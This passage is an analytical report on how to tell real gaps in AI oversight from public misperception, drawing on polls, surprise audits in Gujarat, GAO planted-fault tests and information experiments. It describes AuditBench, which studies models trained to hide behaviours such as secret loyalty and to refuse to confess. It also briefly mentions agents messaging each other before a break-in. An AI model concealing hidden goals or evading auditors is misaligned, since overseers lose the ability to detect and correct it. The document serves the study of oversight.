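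There are some signs that Europeans feel better protected. HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* (2026) reports a European Commission survey in which 51 per cent thought their digital rights were well protected, up from 44 per cent a year earlier. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports a nine-country poll by the firm Mandate, in which 35 per cent of people in continental Europe said AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 50 per cent of Americans and 46 per cent of Britons. The EU's rules may have contributed, but "digital rights" covers far more than AI, and Europe differs from the US and Britain in many other ways. In the Forsa poll, 68 per cent of Germans had little or no trust in government policy to limit AI's harms.

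### Where the public underrates and overrates oversight

The clearest evidence that the public underrates existing oversight comes from the EU, where most people did not know that the AI Act existed and some of them also said regulation was inadequate. Their unawareness was partly understandable in early 2025, because the Act's first bans took effect only that February. Germans who still have not heard of the Act are now unaware of much more oversight, because the EU AI Office can now enforce the Act's rules for frontier models.

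How mistaken Americans are when they say AI is unregulated depends on what they mean. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained to the Associated Press that AI companies were being left to do "whatever they want" without regulation. She was talking about the president's policy, and the federal government does leave the testing of frontier models voluntary. But California regulates the largest developers, and since 2024 Utah has required some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with AI. Pollsters who ask only whether the government does "enough" can't distinguish people who know that federal testing is voluntary from people who think nobody tests the models at all.

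Evidence that people believe in oversight that does not exist is weaker, because pollsters have hardly looked for it. India is the most plausible case in the Melbourne study. It had no dedicated AI law, yet 73 per cent of respondents found the safeguards adequate, and at least 24 per cent did so without knowing of any rule. They may have been thinking of general laws on privacy or fraud that do apply to AI. In the US, at least 12 per cent called safeguards adequate without knowing of any rule. But Americans who are satisfied with oversight do not necessarily overrate it. Some of the 22 per cent who told Annenberg that the government had done about the right amount may know how little it requires and approve.

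## How to tell a governance gap from a perception gap

The same poll can support opposite conclusions about AI oversight, so choosing between them requires other evidence. An opinion piece for Global Government Forum criticised deregulation in Britain and the EU by pointing out that the public "have never wanted regulation more". The University of Melbourne and KPMG, looking at similar answers, suggest that people may think the rules are inadequate partly because they have not heard of them.

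### Two claims that could fail

Each claim has to be specific enough for evidence to contradict it. The claim of a governance gap could be that, in fewer than nine in ten serious breaches of a company's written safety commitments, an outsider with the power to stop the breach learns of it within 30 days.

A perception gap could mean that most people who call oversight inadequate underrate the oversight that exists, and that at least one in ten of them would change their minds if they knew the facts. This claim would fail if they were already well informed, or if learning the facts didn't change their views. A similar claim could be made about people who overrate oversight and call it adequate. These thresholds are only examples, but without some threshold almost any result could be made to fit.

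Both claims can be true, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence against the other. The table shows what we would expect to see if each were true.

| Observation | If there is a governance gap | If worried people underrate oversight | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority wants more regulation | Expected | Expected | **Decides nothing** |
| Most people distrust AI companies and government | Expected | Expected | **Decides nothing** |
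| News reports of AI incidents increase | Expected, because failures go unchecked | Expected, because the reports alarm people | **Decides nothing** |
| Unannounced audits find breaches that nobody reported | Often | No prediction | Governance gap |
| Overseers miss planted faults | Often | No prediction | Governance gap |
| An outside body could have learned of a past incident in time and acted | Rarely | No prediction | Governance gap |
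| Worried people do badly on a quiz about oversight | No prediction | Expected, with errors towards too little oversight | Perception gap |
| People become less worried when they learn what oversight exists | No prediction | Expected | Perception gap |

Better statistics would not fix the problem with the first three rows. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults to test whether distrust and perceived risk predict support for slowing AI down or banning some kinds of it. Even a very strong link would not show whether the distrust was deserved.

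### How far a result should move an opinion

Odds make the difference between useful and useless evidence easy to see. The rule is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the gap is real ÷ chance of the result if it is not).

Suppose someone starts at even odds that there is a governance gap, and an unannounced audit then finds serious unreported breaches. If the chance of this result is 60 per cent when the gap is real and 20 per cent when it is not, the result triples the odds of a gap to 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent.

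Next, a poll finds that most people want more regulation. If the chance of that result is 90 per cent whether or not oversight is adequate, the poll multiplies the odds by 90 ÷ 90 = 1. The odds stay at 3 to 1 and the probability at 75 per cent, even after ten more polls like it.

A clean audit would also have been informative. On the same figures, the chance of one is 40 per cent if the gap is real and 80 per cent if it is not, so a clean result would lower the probability of a gap from 50 to 33 per cent. But if the company had a month's warning and tidied up, the chance of finding breaches might be 25 per cent with a gap and 20 per cent without one. Finding breaches would then raise the probability only from 50 to 56 per cent, and finding none would lower it only to 48 per cent.

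### Unannounced audits

The best evidence on what surprise checks can reveal comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Heavily polluting plants there must submit a yearly audit, and they used to choose and pay the auditor themselves. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For a random half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. A technical agency repeated a fifth of these auditors' readings without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

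Surprise checks at the other plants showed that 29 per cent of ordinary audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, many of them only just below it. The new system cut false reports by 80 per cent, and the plants under it also polluted less. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people. The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

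Gujarat's old audit system looked strict on paper. Auditors had to requalify every two years and could lose their licence for false reports, and a plant that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity. Someone who judged oversight there by these rules would have badly overrated it.

Under the White House Accord, AI companies now choose their own auditors. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* approves of this because it avoids the problems of government licensing. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the text sets no detailed standards for what an auditor must test. AI evaluators may be more honest than Gujarat's auditors, and some of them refuse company money. But the incentive is similar, and nobody has published a surprise check that would show whether it affects their audits.

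Checks on AI companies' promises have mostly relied on what the companies disclose. For MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024), journalists asked the signatories of the 2023 White House commitments what they had done, and outside experts reviewed the replies. This is a reasonable way to learn what companies claim, but a company is unlikely to volunteer a breach.

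A surprise audit can only test a commitment that leaves a record. OpenAI's rule about pausing work after severe alerts is a good candidate. An auditor could arrive on a random day, draw 50 past alerts from the logs and check what happened after each. If staff had ignored the rule in one case out of ten, a sample of 50 would have only about a 0.5 per cent chance (0.9⁵⁰) of missing every breach. The auditor would have to take the logs directly from the monitoring software, because a company that chose the 50 alerts itself could leave out the breaches.

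### Planted faults

If an audit finds no faults, there may be none, or the auditor may have missed them. Planting a fault tests whether the auditor misses faults, because the person who planted it knows what the auditor should find.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tested the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) this way. For GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators set up shell companies, forged licences and ordered radioactive material. Two sellers shipped quantities large enough to injure someone permanently. The investigators refused the deliveries, so the material never left the control of the sellers and shippers. The NRC said that a third order failed because someone identified the licence as fraudulent, and that the public was never in danger.

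Forgeries succeeded in two of only three attempts, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 99 per cent. The two successes still prove that the checks could fail, at a regulator with far more staff and power than any AI body.

Overseers of AI face a harder version of this test, because the fault may be inside a model that conceals it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. They trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0 per cent with the best extra tool, which generated many varied prompts.

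These figures show that a clean report can be weak evidence that a model hides nothing. Suppose an auditor starts at even odds that a model hides something, uses the best tool and finds nothing. If the tool misses 42 per cent of hidden behaviours and never raises a false alarm, the auditor should still put the chance at about 30 per cent. If the auditor had used ordinary chat and found nothing, the chance would be 39 per cent. False alarms would make a clean report weaker evidence still, but AuditBench could not measure them because every model in it had a hidden behaviour.

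Unlike a real auditor, the investigator knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. But it ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool reached 86.6 per cent on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but it gave little or no help with the models that had learned from examples and had the toughest training against confession. Whoever plants the faults can therefore make an overseer look good or bad, which is a reason not to let the company or the overseer choose how they are planted.

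Planting a problem for overseers to find also has to be safe. GAO abandoned a similar test of customs checks over safety and security concerns. With AI, a tester could insert a false record of a switched-off monitor into a company's logs and see whether its embedded evaluators noticed, without running any agent unmonitored.

### Whether a regulator could have known and acted

A different kind of test is to reconstruct when the first warning of a real incident appeared, then work out whether any outside body could have learned of the warning and what that body could have done.

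The first known warning of the Hugging Face break-in came on 12 May, 60 days before the attack began. California's reporting rule probably did not cover a message between agents in training, the EU AI Office could not yet enforce its rules, and CAISI and UK AISI depended on OpenAI to tell them. None of them could have ordered OpenAI to stop. This is a governance gap if the standard is that an outsider must be able to prevent such an attack.

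The Medicare breach is a more mixed case. No known warning preceded it, so even a powerful regulator might not have prevented it. But a strict duty to notify victims as soon as OpenAI logged the breach could have shortened the Australian agency's 83-day wait by about 29 days.

Hindsight is the main weakness of this test. A message that looks like an obvious warning after an incident may have looked like one oddity among thousands when it was sent. A fairer version would show experienced inspectors real warnings, some that were followed by incidents and some that came to nothing, and ask which they would have acted on.

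A regulator can also learn of a fault and fail to fix it. In 2007, GAO showed that it could alter a genuine nuclear licence and use it to arrange a dangerous purchase. GAO tried again in 2016, and the controls worked in two cases out of three. By July 2022, the NRC had carried out none of GAO's 2016 recommendations. It had reminded sellers to verify licences and planned new rules for late 2023, but planned no immediate correction. The NRC already knew about the fault, so more information alone would not have closed the gap.

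### What people know, and whether it matters

A quiz can show whether people misjudge oversight. Researchers at De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank and banking supervisor, have tested this for years. In a 2022 survey, only 42 per cent of people knew that DNB issues and revokes banking licences. People who knew a lot about supervision were 2.8 times as likely as those who knew very little to trust it a great deal.

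*What drives trust in the financial sector supervisor?* (van der Cruijsen, Doll and de Haan, 2022) found an association between knowledge and trust among more than 2,000 consumers, but this does not show that one causes the other. People who already trust the supervisor may pay more attention to what it publishes. Trust had also fallen sharply during the financial crisis, when people had good reason to doubt bank supervision regardless of what they knew about licences.

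Quizzes about AI rarely cover oversight. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured preferences on regulation and then asked three factual questions, whose answers were face recognition, Anthropic and deepfakes. Someone could get all three right without knowing whether the government can block a model. A more useful quiz would ask whether any government body tests frontier models before release, whether US law requires it, and who can order a company to stop. It should also record whether each wrong answer overstates or understates oversight, since believing CAISI can ban a model is the opposite error from never having heard of it.

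To find out whether errors cause the worry, researchers have to correct them for some people and not for others. They would tell a random half of respondents what oversight exists, then ask everyone whether it is adequate. Random assignment should make the two halves otherwise alike.

No published experiment seems to have done this for frontier AI, but researchers have used the method on related subjects. In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered an experiment that measures 1,500 people's support for AI regulation after they watch a short video. Each person sees a video about technology replacing workers, technology making workers more productive, or an unrelated economics topic, followed by a comprehension check. An experiment on oversight could use the same design with videos about oversight.

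Suppose 750 people get no information and 68 per cent of them call oversight inadequate, while 750 others are given a text with the facts and 60 per cent say the same. The difference of 8 points has a margin of error of about 5, so it is probably real. Ignorance would then explain about an eighth of the dissatisfaction, and most critics would still call oversight inadequate after getting the facts. The true effect of knowledge could be larger, since some people will not read the text or believe it. Researchers should still include everyone in the comparison, because people who pass a comprehension check may differ from those who fail.

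Trust should not be the only outcome measured. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a planned comparison of different warnings about AI health advice, will measure both trust and people's confidence in deciding whether to rely on the advice. Its hypotheses are that explaining how the errors arise will lower trust and raise that confidence. Good information about AI oversight could likewise make people more worried but also more certain about what worries them.

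### When the results are hard to read

Both gaps can exist at once, and people can underestimate some of an overseer's powers while overestimating others. DutchNews reported in *‘Public expects too much from banking supervision’* (2010) that many Dutch people did not know about the power of DNB, the Dutch central bank, over licences, yet 62 per cent expected it to stop banks going bankrupt, which DNB called impossible. Van der Cruijsen, De Haan and colleagues, in *Knowledge and opinions about banking supervision*, similarly found that people knew little and often expected more than supervisors could deliver. A single "knowledge" score would hide these opposite errors. If audits of AI companies find unreported breaches and a quiz finds that the public overrates the auditors, both results should be reported, since neither disproves the other.

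Experts can also share the public's mistake. Before the Boeing 737 Max crashes, most passengers and most aviation specialists would probably have said that the aircraft's certification was sound. A survey that used the specialists' opinions as the right answers would have found no perception gap. AI experts can make the same kind of mistake. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools which turned up good evidence when tested alone did not help the investigator find the hidden behaviour, so an expert who had seen only the standalone tests would have overrated them. Evaluators told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves elsewhere. The right answers in a survey should therefore come from laws, records and audit results wherever possible. Where only expert opinion is available, agreement between experts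 and the public is weak evidence that either is right.

Reassurance can reduce worry without improving oversight. Pfeuffer, in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed participants fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label for trustworthiness. Because the products did not exist, any difference in trust between labels could not come from a difference in safety. Audits could also affect trust without affecting safety. In the Melbourne study, 74 per cent of people said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if an independent third party vouched for it, but the question left out what the third party would check. The Cato Institute argues that audits under the Accord will assure the public that companies take the highest standard of care. That would be good if the audits could detect carelessness, but Gujarat's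 certificates offered the same assurance.

An information experiment with a third group can show whether a half-truth has reassured people. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) used this kind of design for tax, welfare and bail decisions. Some people read only about the benefits of AI, while others also read, for example, that humans might be unable to fully contest its decisions. For frontier AI, one group would read that CAISI and UK AISI test models, and another would also read that neither can block a release. If only the first group became less worried, the half-truth had reassured them.

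Some disagreement about oversight comes from values and would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. If researchers could prove that the yearly risk of losing control of AI was one in a million, Stuart Russell would still call oversight inadequate, because his limit is one in 100 million, while someone who accepts more risk in return for new medicines might call it excellent. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup question that is largely about values, asking about keeping safety rules even if AI develops more slowly.

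In practice, values and factual beliefs are mixed, because people who prefer speed may also think the danger is small. Researchers can separate them by asking everyone to judge the same hypothetical case, in which outsiders catch nine in ten serious breaches within a month, a missed breach has a stated chance of causing a disaster, and the checks delay each model by eight weeks. If people who disagreed about real oversight agree about this case, they had disagreed about facts. If they still disagree, more audits will not help, and voters and legislators should settle the question.

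### What companies and others would have to disclose

Most of these tests are impossible without records that only the companies, overseers and pollsters hold. The most useful disclosures would be:

- each version of a company's safety commitments, with its dates and the records that would show whether the company kept them;
- for every serious incident, the dates when it began, when the first warning appeared, when staff understood it, and when they told the victim and any regulator;
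- who chose and paid each auditor, whether the company had advance notice, what the auditor could see, and the result, including clean results;
- how many faults a tester planted, who designed them and how many the overseers missed, published once the test is over;
- what each government body learned about an incident, when it learned it and what it did next;
- the full wording of polls and quizzes, with anonymous answers that let others compare knowledge with opinion.

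Companies may begin independent evaluations without a new law. Miles Brundage, who founded a nonprofit that promotes AI audits, expects insurers to demand such evaluations before they cover businesses that build or depend on AI, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. An insurer that pays for undetected failures would have a financial reason to ask for the incident dates and the missed faults, but it might not share the answers.
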